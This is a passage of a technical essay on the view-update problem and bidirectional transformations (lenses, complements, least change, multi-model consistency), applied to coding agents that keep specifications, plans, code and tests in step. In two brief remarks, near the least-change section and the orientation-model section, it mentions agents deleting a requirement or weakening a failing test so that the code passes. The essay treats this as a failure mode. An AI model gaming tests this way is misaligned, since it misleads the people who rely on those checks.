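The more of the code a complement holds constant, the fewer changes to the specification can be translated into code. If the complement is the entire code, no change can be translated. More generally, Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that if one complement can be computed from another, and so contains no more information, it permits every edit that the other permits, with the same result. A complement is minimal if no other complement contains strictly less information. If every view had exactly one minimal complement, a system could use it by default without asking anyone to choose.

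Only trivial views have one. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that a view has a unique minimal complement only if it is constant, and so reports nothing about the source, or if it determines the source completely. (They count two complements as the same if each can be computed from the other.)

The proof shows that for any complement, rest, there is a minimal complement other than rest. If the view is not trivial, there are two programs, p and q, with the same specification, and a third program, r, with a different one. Because rest must distinguish p from q, it must also give r a different value from at least one of them, say p. The proof then defines a new function that agrees with rest everywhere except on p and r, which share a value that rest never uses. The new function is still a complement, because p and r already differ in their specifications. But it no longer distinguishes p from r,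 so rest cannot be computed from it. Some minimal complement contains no more information than the new function, so it cannot be rest.

Brennan (2022), in *Re-looking at the View Update Problem*, applies the construction to a table that can contain a, b, both, or neither. The view shows whether a is present. One complement shows whether b is present. The construction yields another, which amounts to the number of entries in the table. Neither complement can be computed from the other. If the table contains only b and someone adds a to the view, keeping b gives a table with both entries, whereas keeping the number of entries the same replaces b with a. If the table is empty, a cannot be added without changing the number of entries.

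The result of making the smallest change to the code depends on how the code stores the limits. If it stores the free and paid limits separately, the smallest edit changes one number and gives (200, 900). If it contains the lines `free = 100` and `total = 1000` and calculates the paid limit as the difference, the smallest edit still changes only the first line, but the paid limit falls to 800. A requester who has never seen the code can't know which of these results a "minimal" change will produce. The instruction to change nothing else has the same weakness.

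Sometimes the candidates do not even differ in size. Bancilhon and Spyratos describe a product table with a cost, a sale price, a profit (price minus cost) and a profit rate (profit divided by cost). The view shows the cost, and someone lowers it by 10%. With illustrative figures, the possible results are:

| What stays constant | Cost | Price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% |
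| Price | 90 | 150 | 60 | 67% |
| Profit | 90 | 140 | 50 | 56% |
| Profit rate | 90 | 135 | 45 | 50% |

Each policy changes three of the four numbers. Whether the saving should go to the shop or its customers is a business decision, and the edited view contains no information about which to choose.

Foster and colleagues describe a condition, proposed by Stephen Hegner, that settles some cases. An edit that only adds entries to the view should only add entries to the database, and an edit that only deletes entries should only delete them. Such an edit then has only one translation, whichever complement is used. In Brennan's table, the condition rules out removing b in order to add a. A comparable rule for agents would be that adding a feature to the specification must not remove an old one from the code. The rule wouldn't cover changing a limit from 100 to 200, because that change replaces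 one value with another.

### Edits that nobody can undo

The theorem requires that users be able to cancel any edit through the view. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, objected to this requirement. He wrote that dropping it makes other reasonable translations acceptable, and he presented one that preserves no complement. His translator does not contradict the theorem, because it works on a set of edits that is not complete.

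*Properties and Update Semantics of Consistent Views* (Gottlob, Paolini and Zicari, 1985) gives a practical example of a shop whose database records every item in stock by its number, while the salesperson's view shows only how many intact items of each product are left. Selling an item lowers the count by one, and the database removes the item with the lowest number, which has usually been in stock longest.

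No complement stays constant under this policy. Suppose one possible stock consists of items 66 and 87, and another of items 70 and 87. The view shows 2 for both, so any complement must have a different value for each. After one sale, both stocks consist of item 87 alone. A constant complement would still have two different values, which is impossible because the stocks are now identical. The lens proof fails here because it moves the code to a reference specification and then back, and a salesperson who can only sell cannot reverse a sale.

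The shop's policy is still predictable in one sense, which Gottlob and colleagues call consistency. In a consistent view, the old database and the effect of an edit on the view determine the new database, whatever sequence of operations produced that effect. If the salesperson sells two items, the two with the lowest numbers are removed, whether they are sold in one transaction or two. Gottlob and colleagues prove that every view with a constant complement is consistent, but the shop is a counterexample to the converse. They extend the theory of Bancilhon and Spyratos to all consistent views by allowing an edit to lose some of the information in the complement.

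Adding an operation that reverses a sale can break consistency. In another version of the shop, a sale removes the item with the highest number, and a purchase adds an item numbered one higher than the highest in stock. If the shop starts with items 66 and 87, selling and then buying leaves items 66 and 67, while buying and then selling leaves items 66 and 87. The view shows 2 either way. Consistency matters when several people edit at once, because Gottlob and colleagues also prove that if two transactions on a consistent view give the same result in either order, so do their translations.

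An agent that deletes a feature's code when the feature leaves the specification resembles the salesperson. No later edit to the specification can reverse the deletion. This matters less to a developer, who can restore the old code from version control, than to someone who works only with the specification. Foster and colleagues report a distinction by Hegner that fits this case. Holding a complement constant suits users who should not have to know about the underlying database, though it allows them fewer edits, while looser policies suit users who know that they are editing the database through a view.

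Franconi and Guagliardo (2012), in *On the Translatability of View Updates*, cite Lechtenbörger's result that edits to a view of an SQL database have translations under a constant complement exactly when users can undo all their effects through further edits to the view. The view need not offer the reversing operation. For example, Gottlob and colleagues describe a view that lets a shop record purchases but not cancel them, while the list of products and prices stays constant.

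### How hard it is to find a translation

Even when a translation exists, finding it may take too long. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time.

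Cosmadakis (1983), in *Translating Updates of Relational Database Views*, studied a deliberately simple setting. The database is a single table, each view keeps some of its columns, and the constraints are mostly rules of the form "the department determines the manager". The thesis, whose supervisor Christos Papadimitriou co-wrote the journal version of the work, contains results of both kinds:

- Checking whether two given views are complements takes polynomial time.
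- So does finding a complement with no redundant column. The algorithm starts with every column and drops those it can do without, one at a time.
- Deciding whether a complement with a given number of columns exists is NP-complete, so finding the one with the fewest columns is hard.
- Once someone has chosen the complement, checking whether a new row can go into the view takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of rows in the view.

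Finding the smallest complement is therefore the hard part, and a team can avoid it by naming a complement or by accepting any complement without redundant columns. Franconi and Guagliardo extend the polynomial-time check to several views of one table, with richer constraints. Their check applies to one edit to one state of the data. They also give a method for showing that an edit has a translation in every possible state, but it may miss some edits that have one.

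The polynomial result applies when the view is given as a full list of rows. Cosmadakis shows that the check becomes much harder if the view is given in a compressed form, which can be exponentially shorter than the list. A written specification resembles the compressed form because one sentence, such as "every administrator may read every report", can stand for thousands of individual permissions.

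*On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) studies deletions from views that combine several tables. In its example, one table records which users belong to which groups, another records which groups may open which files, and the view lists the files each user can open. The task is to remove one entry from the view by deleting rows from the tables, without removing any other entry.

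Say that Alice belongs to groups 1 and 2 and Bob to group 1. Both groups may open the budget, and group 2 may also open the plan. The view therefore contains Alice with the budget, Alice with the plan and Bob with the budget. The requester wants Alice to lose the budget and nothing else to change. For each group, the system must either remove Alice from it or remove the budget from it, which gives four combinations:

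- Removing Alice from both groups costs her the plan.
- Removing the budget from both groups costs Bob the budget.
- Removing the budget from group 1 and Alice from group 2 does both kinds of damage.
- Removing Alice from group 1 and the budget from group 2 does exactly what the requester asked.

With n shared groups there are 2ⁿ combinations. Buneman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a harmless one exists is NP-hard for queries that join tables and then drop columns, as this one does, even with only two tables of two columns each. It is also NP-hard for queries that use joins and unions. If the query only selects rows, drops columns and takes unions, a harmless deletion always exists and is easy to find. The problem is also tractable for queries that only select and join, and for queries that join tables on keys. Buneman and colleagues say most joins in practice are on keys.

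They also showed that finding the smallest set of rows to delete, regardless of the damage to the view, is NP-hard for the same two combinations of operations, although for joins with dropped columns their proof uses a query that joins a growing number of tables. So the rule "make the smallest change" can be slow to follow as well as unreliable. But these are all worst-case results, and a computer would solve the case with Alice and Bob instantly.

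### From database views to prose and programs

The hardness results carry over least directly, because they concern particular kinds of queries over tables. They apply to software where it contains the same problem, for example in its access rules. The theorems do not cover prose specifications, so they cannot be used to estimate how long an agent needs to act on one. For formal specifications of arbitrary programs, the problem is worse than NP-hard, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same. For programs in some restricted languages, this can be decided.

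The results showing that some edits have no translation apply where a team can say exactly which programs and specifications it allows, as in the logging example or a free limit of 1,200 under a fixed total of 1,000. With prose specifications, a team can rarely prove that an edit has no translation, because an agent can usually add a setting, a file or a database column to hold whatever the old code could not. Bancilhon and Spyratos's theorem also assumes a translator that obeys its conditions exactly. An agent whose output varies from run to run may not follow any single policy that the theorem could describe.

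Non-uniqueness carries over to specifications and code almost unchanged, because the theory treats views and sources as arbitrary sets and does not depend on tables. It arises whenever two programs meet the new specification but differ in a way the requester cares about. Formalization does not remove the problem, because a verifier will accept both (200, 900) and (200, 800) as satisfying "free = 200". Faster hardware would find both sooner but would not determine which one the requester wants.

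The right choice is clear for most details that a specification omits. Nobody expects the log format to change along with the free limit, and an agent that leaves unrelated code alone will usually be right. The choice is harder when an omitted detail is connected to the edited one, as the two limits are connected through server capacity. An agent may find evidence of the connection in the code, such as a comment that the servers can handle 1,000 requests, but otherwise it can only guess.

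The requester can prevent the guess by adding either "the paid limit stays at 900" or "the total stays at 1,000" to the specification. Cosmadakis describes the same procedure for databases. The user names a complement before editing, probably with the system's help, and the system then translates each edit or rejects it. According to Foster and colleagues, Keller later proposed that the system ask the user about possible ambiguities when the user defines the view. For the service, the system would ask what should happen to the paid limit before anyone changes the free one.

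## Keeping specification, plan, code and tests consistent together

Suppose the requester settles the question of the two limits by writing that the total stays at 1,000 because the servers can't handle more, and that paying customers come first in any conflict. The code needs only the numbers, so the reason and the priority appear only in the specification. Similarly, the log format and the choice of storage appear only in the code.

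A lens cannot represent such a specification, because its view contains only what get can compute from the source. If a developer lowers the free limit to 80 in the code and an agent uses get to update the specification, the new specification has the right number but no reason or priority. The agent could guess at a reason, but the specification would no longer contain the one the requester gave.

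Stevens, in *Towards an algebraic theory of bidirectional transformations*, treats it as usual in software for a design model and the code to each contain information that the other lacks. According to Stevens (2021), in *Theory and Practice of Networks of Models*, such a problem is bidirectional when the information is in separate parts, people may record new decisions in more than one of them, and a change to one part may require a change to another. Developers patch code by hand, and those patches contain decisions, so an agent can't treat the code as output and recompute it from the specification, as it could if people edited only the specification.

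### A relation and two restorers

A consistency relation is the set of pairs of specification and code that count as agreeing. Write R(a, c) when specification a agrees with code c. Two functions repair a disagreement. The forward restorer, fwd(a, c), returns new code, and the backward restorer, back(a, c), returns a new specification. Stevens places two conditions on them:

- Correctness: the result is consistent, so R(a, fwd(a, c)) and R(back(a, c), c) always hold.
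- Hippocraticness: consistent artefacts are left alone, so if R(a, c) holds, then fwd(a, c) = c and back(a, c) = a. The name alludes to the doctor's duty to do no harm.

Suppose the specification contains a limit and a reason, (100, "server capacity"), and the code contains a limit and a storage setting, (100, Redis). They are consistent when the limits are equal. If a developer changes the code to (80, Redis), back returns the specification (80, "server capacity"). If the requester then raises the limit to 120, fwd returns the code (120, Redis). Each restorer copies the new limit to the other side and leaves that side's reason or storage setting unchanged.

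A tool that restores consistency between a specification and its code needs to read both, whichever one it updates. When several programs share a specification, a well-behaved put (the function that updates the code from the specification) must use the old code, because it has to leave code that already matches the specification unchanged. Stevens shows that the same reasoning applies in both directions. If two different specifications agree with the same code, no function of the code alone can return each of them unchanged.

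A lens is the special case where R(a, c) means get(c) = a. The forward restorer is put, and the backward restorer is get, which ignores the old specification. Then put is correct when the PutGet law holds and hippocratic when the GetPut law holds.

The more general form suits language models better in one respect, because it allows several descriptions to be consistent with the same code. A model that describes the same code differently on each run cannot serve as get. With the general form, an agent instead needs a reliable way to judge whether a given specification and program agree, and it must leave the specification unchanged when they do. That is still difficult when the specification is written in prose, but it only requires a yes-or-no answer about two existing documents.

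The two conditions guarantee very little once the artefacts disagree. In Stevens's example, one side contains composers with their nationalities and dates, and the other contains an ordered list of names and nationalities. A bad pair of restorers can be correct and hippocratic. They leave consistent data alone, but at the slightest disagreement the forward restorer discards the user's ordering and the backward restorer sets every composer's dates to 2005–2009. Likewise, an agent that updates one limit in a specification and also rewrites every reason in it breaks neither condition.

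### Symmetric lenses and edit lenses

A symmetric lens keeps the information private to each side in a third place, also called a complement. In the example with the limit, the complement is the pair ("server capacity", Redis). One function takes a changed specification and the complement, and returns new code and a new complement. Another does the same from code to specification. The laws require that translating the result straight back returns the artefact it came from and leaves the new complement unchanged.

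The main advantage of symmetric lenses is that they can be chained. Wagner (2014), in *Symmetric Edit Lenses*, notes that earlier symmetric approaches lacked this operation. For example, a plan might contain information that is in neither the specification nor the code, such as the order of work. To translate a new specification into code through the plan, an agent needs the old plan. With ordinary lenses it could derive the old plan from the code, but here the code doesn't contain the order of work. A chain of symmetric lenses keeps that order in the complement, which for an agent means storing the plan and updating it whenever the specification or the code changes.

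Edit lenses translate descriptions of changes instead of finished documents. Wagner's motivating problem is matching the entries of two lists. The simplest put function for lists pairs entries by position, and if the view has become shorter, it drops entries from the end of the source.

Suppose a service's code has a timeout for each operation: 2 seconds for search, 60 for export and 5 for login. The specification lists only the names, and the requester deletes search. Matching entries by position then gives export the 2-second timeout from search, and login the 60-second timeout from export. GetPut and PutGet both hold because the names are correct, but any export that needs a minute now fails. An edit lens instead receives the edit "delete the first entry" and deletes the first entry in the code, so export keeps its 60 seconds. Its laws require that an empty edit translate to an empty edit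 and, for real changes, that translating two edits in turn have the same effect as translating them as one.

Using the edit requires someone to record it. Stevens uses only the finished documents, partly because that method works regardless of which tool people used to change them. A coding agent often has an advantage over a database here, because the request ("remove search") already describes the edit. A team that passes on only the revised specification loses that description.

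### Least change and least surprise

In an unpublished paper of 1998, Lambert Meertens proposed that whatever restores a broken constraint "should change no more than is needed to restore the constraint". With a distance d between programs, this principle of least change becomes a formula. For every program c′ that agrees with the specification a,

d(c, fwd(a, c)) ≤ d(c, c′).

Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues explain in *On principles of Least Change and Least Surprise for bidirectional transformations* that the principle of least change is hard to use because there is no natural way to measure the size of a change. For example, a restructuring that takes one menu click in one editor may take many manual steps in another, so it is unclear whether it counts as small.

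Even a sensible distance measure can favour the wrong repair. In one of their examples, a design model marks some classes as persistent, and each marked class must have tests that match its operations. A developer changes the tests for one class because a type in the code has changed from `int` to `long`. The expected repair is to make the same change throughout the class's description in the design. Removing the mark is a smaller edit that also restores consistency, but it deletes the requirement for matching tests. An agent reconciling a specification with failing tests could likewise delete the requirement.

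*Towards a Principle of Least Surprise for Bidirectional Transformations* (Cheney, Gibbons and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, suggests also counting changes to the links between artefacts. Removing the mark is a tiny edit to the design, but it breaks a link for every public operation of the class. A distance that includes those links could therefore favour the expected repair. The team would have to maintain the links, which takes considerable work for prose requirements.

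Making the least change at each step of a chain also does not guarantee the least change overall. The plan closest to the old one may force a rewrite of half the code, while a slightly more distant plan would have needed one new line. Finding the least change can also be slow. Cheney and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, building on Buneman and colleagues' result on smallest deletions. An existing tool that searches for the nearest consistent model is too slow for anything but toy cases, and it often finds several equally near ones.

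They therefore propose aiming for reasonable rather than optimal behaviour, and they call this least surprise. The weak version requires that if two artefacts agree and someone makes a small edit to one, the resulting change to the other is also small. The strong version also covers a developer who is editing the code at the same time. If the requester makes a small edit just before the artefacts are reconciled, the developer should end up with nearly the same code as without that edit.

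Mathematicians would normally express this as continuity, but ordinary continuity is useless for software. It constrains only what happens as edits become arbitrarily small, and a document has a smallest possible edit, so every restorer passes. A stronger condition sets a fixed bound K:

d(fwd(a, c), fwd(a′, c)) ≤ K × d(a, a′).

This condition is not trivial, but good restorers will sometimes violate it. Changing "prices in euros" to "prices in any currency" takes two words in a specification and may affect hundreds of lines of code. Cheney and colleagues expect such bounds to hold only in some regions, and suggest that a tool could ask the user to confirm a change that might be surprising. When a small edit to the specification produces a large patch, it is better to ask the requester about it than to reject the patch automatically.

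### Requirements that involve three artefacts

Suppose a request passes through a gateway, a search service and a database in turn, and the specification allows 300 ms in total. Three teams, or three agents, each maintain one component. For each pair of components, they write a check that the two latencies add up to at most 300 ms. If each component takes 150 ms, every check passes because each pair adds up to exactly 300 ms, but the whole request takes 450 ms.

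No set of pairwise checks can accept exactly the designs whose three components total at most 300 ms. The checks would have to accept the valid designs (150, 150, 0), (150, 0, 150) and (0, 150, 150), so each check would have to accept 150 with 150. Together they would then accept (150, 150, 150), which totals 450 ms. Requiring each pair to total at most 200 ms does guarantee an overall total of at most 300 ms, but it rejects valid designs such as (250, 25, 25).

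Requirements of this kind can also involve code and tests. *Connecting software build with maintaining consistency between models* (Stevens, 2020) describes a project with code, tests and a safety model that records, among other things, whether the system is safety-critical. The code must always pass the tests, and if the system is safety-critical, the tests must also cover enough of the code. Finding a violation of the coverage requirement takes all three, because the code and tests determine the coverage, and the safety model determines whether the requirement applies.

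The standard remedy is to add a fourth artefact. *Multidirectional Transformations and Synchronisations* (Cleve, Kindler and colleagues) reports that Stevens found a three-way relation that no set of pairwise relations can define, and that pairwise relations are enough if an extra model can store the permitted combinations. For the latency requirement, this model could be a budget file with three allocations that add up to at most 300. Each component then needs checking only against its own line in the file. *Multiple Model Synchronization with Multiary Delta Lenses with Amendment and K-Putput* (2019) similarly builds a many-way lens from several ordinary lenses that share one source.

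The budget file makes the requirement checkable, but if the search service needs another 20 ms, someone may still have to decide whether to take it from the database or the gateway.

Shared budgets for time, memory and money are common requirements, but an agent that sees only two artefacts at once cannot check them unless somebody has written the budget down. Researchers, including Klare and Gleitze (2023) in *Termination and Expressiveness of Execution Strategies for Networks of Bidirectional Model Transformations*, still tend to consider the limits of pairwise relations a minor problem in practice. Stevens adds that people find relations among many models hard to think about.

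### How often the translations must run

With several artefacts, repairing one pair can break another. Stevens points out that there may be no state in which all the artefacts agree, that the available repairs may not be able to reach such a state, or that there may be several such states, so the outcome depends on the order of the repairs.

*Finding a Universal Execution Strategy for Model Transformation Networks* (Gleitze, Klare and Burger, 2021) examines how often the repairs must run. It considers networks in which each transformation links two artefacts and may change both, but leaves them alone if they already agree. The paper assumes that different people wrote the transformations without knowing which network the transformations would be used in, and that the transformations' requirements do not contradict each other. An execution strategy chooses which transformation to run next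 and can change the artefacts only by running transformations.

Even in a small project, a transformation may have to run more than once. Suppose an architect adds an interface to a design diagram, and the first transformation adds it to the Java code. The second transformation, which links the code to a description of the project's web interface, adds an entry to that description and creates a new Java class to handle incoming requests. The design diagram now lacks that class, so the first transformation has to run again.

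Gleitze and colleagues use an example with numbers in place of artefacts to show that no fixed number of runs is enough. The example has five numbers in a row, A to E, with a transformation between each pair of neighbours: T2 between A and B, T4 between B and C, T1 between C and D, and T3 between D and E. Each transformation sets both of its numbers to the larger of the two, unless the larger equals the number in the transformation's label, in which case it sets both to one more than that. The row starts as 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

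| Transformations run, in order | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2, T4, T1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| T4, T2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| T4, T1, T3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| T1, T4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| T2, T1, T3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

T4 runs four times, and no other order needs fewer runs. The transformations that raise odd numbers are to the right of T4, and the one that raises 2 is to the left, so the highest number has to cross the middle again after each increase. A longer row with n transformations needs n runs of the middle one, so for any fixed limit on runs per transformation, some network exceeds it.

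Removing the limit creates a different problem, because the process may then never stop. Klare and Gleitze prove this with Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer with an unlimited tape. No program can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts. The proof turns a machine into a network:

1. Each state of the machine becomes an artefact, which contains a copy of the tape, a position on it and a time stamp.
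2. Each transformation performs one step of the machine. It reads the artefact with the later time stamp and writes the next tape, position and time stamp into the other one.
3. At most one transformation has anything to do at any moment, so there is only one possible order.

The artefacts all agree if and only if the machine halts. A strategy that always stopped, and always found a working order of runs when one existed, could therefore decide whether any given machine halts. Since that is impossible, a strategy that always stops must sometimes fail on a network that has a solution.

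The proof depends on artefacts having no size limit. With a fixed maximum size, the question becomes decidable in principle, but Klare and Gleitze see no reasonable maximum to choose. Unlike their strategies, a coding agent can read all the artefacts and write a joint solution without running the transformations one by one. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent must fail on any particular project. It applies more directly to a pipeline of separate agents that each handle one pair of documents and run until nothing changes.

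For such pipelines, Klare and Gleitze recommend adding one transformation at a time and making everything agree again before adding the next. If the newest transformation would still change something that the earlier ones have settled, the strategy stops and reports which transformation it could not fit in. It also returns artefacts that satisfy all the earlier ones, which gives a person somewhere to start. The strategy always terminates, but the number of runs can grow quickly. Gleitze and colleagues derive a bound of 2 × (2ᵐ − 1) runs for m transformations, which is 30 for four transformations and 2,046 for ten. This can become expensive when each run is a paid call to a language model.

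Tools also fail for more ordinary reasons. Stevens writes in *Bidirectionally Tolerating Inconsistency* that there may be no consistent model to return, or the tool may be unable to choose among equally good ones.

### Chains, tests and cycles

These results do not apply to a chain from specification to plan to code if changes only flow forwards. The plan depends on the specification and the code depends on the plan, so each step runs once, after the previous artefact is final, and nothing later changes its output. Stevens notes that when dependencies flow in one direction only, it is enough to recompute whatever is out of date. This is also the setting in which lawful lenses combine into a lawful chain.

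The five numbers above are also in a straight line, but they still need repeated runs because each transformation may change both of its neighbours, so a straight line alone does not provide the protection. A coding agent that amends the plan while it works, for instance because a planned library proves unsuitable, makes the chain two-way. If the planning agent then revises the specification to match, the requester may find that the requirement has changed to suit the code.

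Tests add a cycle. Suppose one agent derives code from the specification, another separately derives tests from it, and the code must pass those tests. The specification then constrains the code both directly and through the tests.

Two agents can read the requirement "at most 100 requests per minute" differently. The coding agent starts a new count at the beginning of each clock minute. The testing agent reads "per minute" as any period of 60 seconds, so its test sends 100 requests at 12:00:50 and ten more at 12:01:05, and expects the service to refuse the last ten. The service accepts them, so the test fails, and a repair agent changes the code to count over the previous 60 seconds. If the coding agent then checks the code against the specification again and still reads "per minute" as a clock minute, it changes the code back, and the coding and repair agents can keep undoing each other's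 changes indefinitely.

Gleitze and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the transformations do not contradict each other. Two language models that read the same sentence independently may do so, so the theorems describe a more favourable situation than many teams face. However, the cycle did expose the ambiguity. If the agent had derived its tests from the code, the tests would also have used clock minutes and everything would have passed.

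Stevens controls the cycle with an orientation model, which records which artefacts a repair may change and in which direction each relation applies. A team could declare that only the requester may change the specification, that the tests follow the specification, and that the code follows both. These directions form no loop, so a repair updates the tests first and then the code. An agent that weakens a failing test to suit the code would break the rule that code follows tests. After an urgent fix in the code, the team can choose different directions for the next repair, so that it updates the specification to match the code.

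The step that updates the code must then satisfy both the specification and the tests, and Stevens allows the step to fail when it can't. In the example, the coding agent would find that its reading of the specification conflicts with the tests, and that it may not change either one. It would have to stop and ask the requester which kind of minute the limit refers to.

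## Languages in which the laws are guaranteed or can be decided

An agent that passes a hundred tests of PutGet may still drop the next edit. Some programming languages offer more than tests, because every program written in them is a well-behaved lens. For others, a checker can decide whether a program is one. Both kinds do this by limiting what a programmer can write, so each language suits only some of the artefacts in a software project.

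### Small lenses with proofs attached

Foster and colleagues start from a few very simple lenses and some operators, called combinators, that build larger lenses from smaller ones. The address book, whose view shows only names and phone numbers, needs one line:

`map (focus Phone default)`

Here `default` stands for a placeholder web address. `focus` consists of two smaller lenses, `filter` and `hoist`, and `map` applies them to every person:

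1. In the get direction, `filter` reduces Pat's entry to the phone number, and `hoist` removes the label "Phone", which leaves the bare number next to Pat's name.
2. In the put direction, `hoist` restores the label on the new number, and `filter` adds the web address from Pat's old entry.
3. Jo has no old entry, so `filter` adds the default address.

The web address survives because `filter` handles it with the constant lens, `const`, whose view here is always empty. If someone could add an email address to that view, `const` would return the old source without the new address and break PutGet. The type of `const` rules this out because it allows only the empty view.

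A lens's type here is a pair of sets, the sources it accepts and the views it can produce and take back. Foster and colleagues proved for each combinator that if the parts are well-behaved at their types, the whole is too. For example, a well-behaved lens from C to B followed by a well-behaved lens from B to A forms a well-behaved lens from C to A. A programmer who joins two such lenses therefore only has to check that the middle sets match. This condition failed earlier, when a planning step added waiting times that the coding step did not recognise.

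A lens that is lawful for each entry may not be lawful when `map` applies it to all the entries. For example, suppose the view must pair "free" with a limit of 100 and "paid" with 900, while the source allows any combination. Copying each entry unchanged can then turn a legal source, "free" with 900, into an illegal view. The rule for `map` therefore requires that the values allowed under one name can appear with any values allowed under the others. Limits that must add up to 1,000 do not meet this requirement.

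The types do not guarantee PutPut, and `map` is one of the operations that break it. If one put deletes Chris from the address book and the next restores Chris with the same number, Chris ends up with the default web address. The types also do not guarantee that put always returns a result when a lens calls itself, as a lens for nested bookmark folders must, so that requires a separate proof. The types are mathematical sets, and the language came without an algorithm for checking that an expression has a given type.

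Programmers must also build everything from the combinators. *Bidirectionalization For The Common People* (2025) objects that programmers cannot describe lenses with programs in the languages they already use. Foster and colleagues designed their language specifically for synchronizing tree-shaped data, such as the bookmark files of different browsers, and did not address the harder database queries.

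### Writing put and deriving get

With combinators, the language's designers make most of the decisions about what put does with hidden information. *Validity Checking of Putback Transformations in Bidirectional Programming*, by Hu, Pacheco and Fischer, lets the programmer write put directly. In its main example, the source is a list of entries tagged A or B, and the view shows only the A entries. If A marks free customers and B marks paying ones, the view lists the free customers. When the edited view is shorter than the old one, one put deletes the surplus free customers, and another turns them into paying ones. Both are consistent with the same get, so a programmer who writes only get has not specified which put to use.

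A programmer who writes put has said everything, because at most one get can satisfy GetPut and PutGet with it. By GetPut, get(c) must be a view that leaves c unchanged when put back. By PutGet, two different views can never produce the same source, so only one view can do this. A put therefore has a lawful get exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Different views always produce different sources, even when put starts from different old sources.
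- For every source, some view leaves it unchanged.

Different views must give different results even when put starts from different old sources. Suppose put adds the view to the old source, where both are whole numbers. From any one old source, different views give different results. But putting 1 into 0 and putting 0 into 1 both give 1, so no get function could recover the correct view in both cases.

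The second condition catches another mistake in the customer example. Suppose put keeps each old free customer and inserts the new one after it, instead of replacing the old one. Then no view leaves a list with a single free customer unchanged, because an empty view deletes the customer and any nonempty view makes the list longer.

Hu and colleagues designed a small language, Pdl, in which a program can decide whether any given put is valid. The checker works in four stages:

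1. It checks that the rules cover every possible input.
2. It checks that every part of the view reaches the result, since otherwise an edit to that part would be lost.
3. It reverses the rules, so that they lead from an updated source back to a view, and checks that they never give two answers. This settles the first condition and yields a candidate for get.
4. It proves by induction that putting that view back leaves the source unchanged.

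The checker accepts every valid put in the language and rejects every invalid one. It works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the put.

This checker works only for a narrow language. A rule may not build an intermediate result and pass it to another function, and it may use each part of the view only once. The put that changes the free limit and leaves the paid limit alone meets these restrictions. The put that keeps the total at 1,000 is also lawful, but the checker cannot confirm it because the result, (a, free + paid − a), uses the new limit a twice. The single-use restriction also excludes a put that writes one setting into two files, which real projects often need.

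### Update strategies for databases

*Programmable View Update Strategies on Relations* (Tran, Kato and Hu, 2019) applies the same idea to database tables. The programmer writes put in Datalog, a query language whose rules define which rows belong in a result. A tool called BIRDS checks the rules, derives get and translates both into SQL for the PostgreSQL database. PostgreSQL alone cannot update even a view that merges two tables into one list, because the view's definition doesn't specify which table should receive a new row.

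In BIRDS the programmer decides. One strategy for the merged list has three rules:

- Delete a row from the first table if the view no longer contains it.
- Do the same for the second table.
- Insert a row into the first table if it is in the view but in neither table.

Suppose the first table contains 1 and the second contains 2 and 4, so the view shows 1, 2 and 4. If someone edits the view to 1, 3 and 4, the rules insert 3 into the first table and delete 2 from the second.

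BIRDS derives get by working out when the rules would change nothing. The two deletion rules change nothing if every row of both tables is in the view, and the insertion rule changes nothing if every row of the view is in one of the tables. Only the merged list meets both conditions, so get returns it. BIRDS then checks PutGet, and also that the rules never insert and delete the same row at once.

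A strategy can do more than insert and delete matching rows. In another example by Tran and colleagues, a view lists employees' current departments. When someone removes an entry from the view, the strategy adds the department to a table of former departments, which preserves the employee's history.

BIRDS can always decide whether a strategy is valid if its rules are written in a restricted form of Datalog. The rules may not be recursive, and they may compare a value with a constant but not test whether one column's value is larger than another's. Each rule that changes a table may mention the view only once and must use all the view's columns. If a rule contains a negated condition, a single positive condition in that rule must mention all the variables in the negated one, and the same holds for the variables in the rule's result.

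This last restriction excludes some common requirements. A primary key requires that two rows with the same identifier never differ in their other columns. Stating this requires comparing values from two different rows, but no single condition contains both. Inner joins, which combine matching rows from two tables, are similarly excluded because neither table alone has all the columns of the combined row.

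Tran and colleagues collected 32 update strategies from textbooks, tutorials, research papers and questions on programming sites, and tried to write them in Datalog by hand. They could express all but one, a view that computes aggregate figures from many rows. Twelve of the 32, including that one, fell outside the restricted form, and all twelve joined tables. For the other eleven, BIRDS passed the checks to Z3, an automated theorem prover that may in principle run forever, and each check finished within four seconds. Going outside the decidable fragment therefore caused little trouble in these tests, although no strategy was longer than 20 lines.

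All of these strategies move rows between tables whose columns stay fixed. A request to split one column into two, or to move a table's data into a new table, changes the schema, and validating a put for the old tables does not show that the schema change is safe.

### Parsers and printers for program text

A program's text and its syntax tree are also a source and a view. A parser turns the text into a tree that records the structure but omits comments, spacing and redundant brackets. A printer turns a tree back into text. Tools that restructure code usually work on the tree, so printing the changed tree with an ordinary printer can lose everything the tree omits.

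BiYacc is a language that generates both a parser and a printer from one program. Zhu, Ko and colleagues, in *Unifying Parsing and Reflective Printing for Fully Disambiguated Grammars*, give this example:

`-a /* a is the variable denoting ... */ * (1 + 1 + (a))`

The tree represents −a as 0 − a and has no comment. A compiler then simplifies 1 + 1 to 2 in the tree. An ordinary printer would produce `(0 - a) * (2 + a)`, which looks as if the compiler had also changed the negation. BiYacc's printer reads the old text as well as the new tree, and it produces

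`-a /* a is the variable denoting ... */ * (2 + (a))`

The parser is get and the printer is put. Zhu, Ko and colleagues explain in *BiYacc*, an earlier paper on the same language, that PutGet then means printed text parses to the tree it came from. GetPut means that printing an unchanged tree leaves the text exactly as it was, including its brackets. BiYacc guarantees both laws for every program written in it because it compiles each program to a language for writing puts that obey them.

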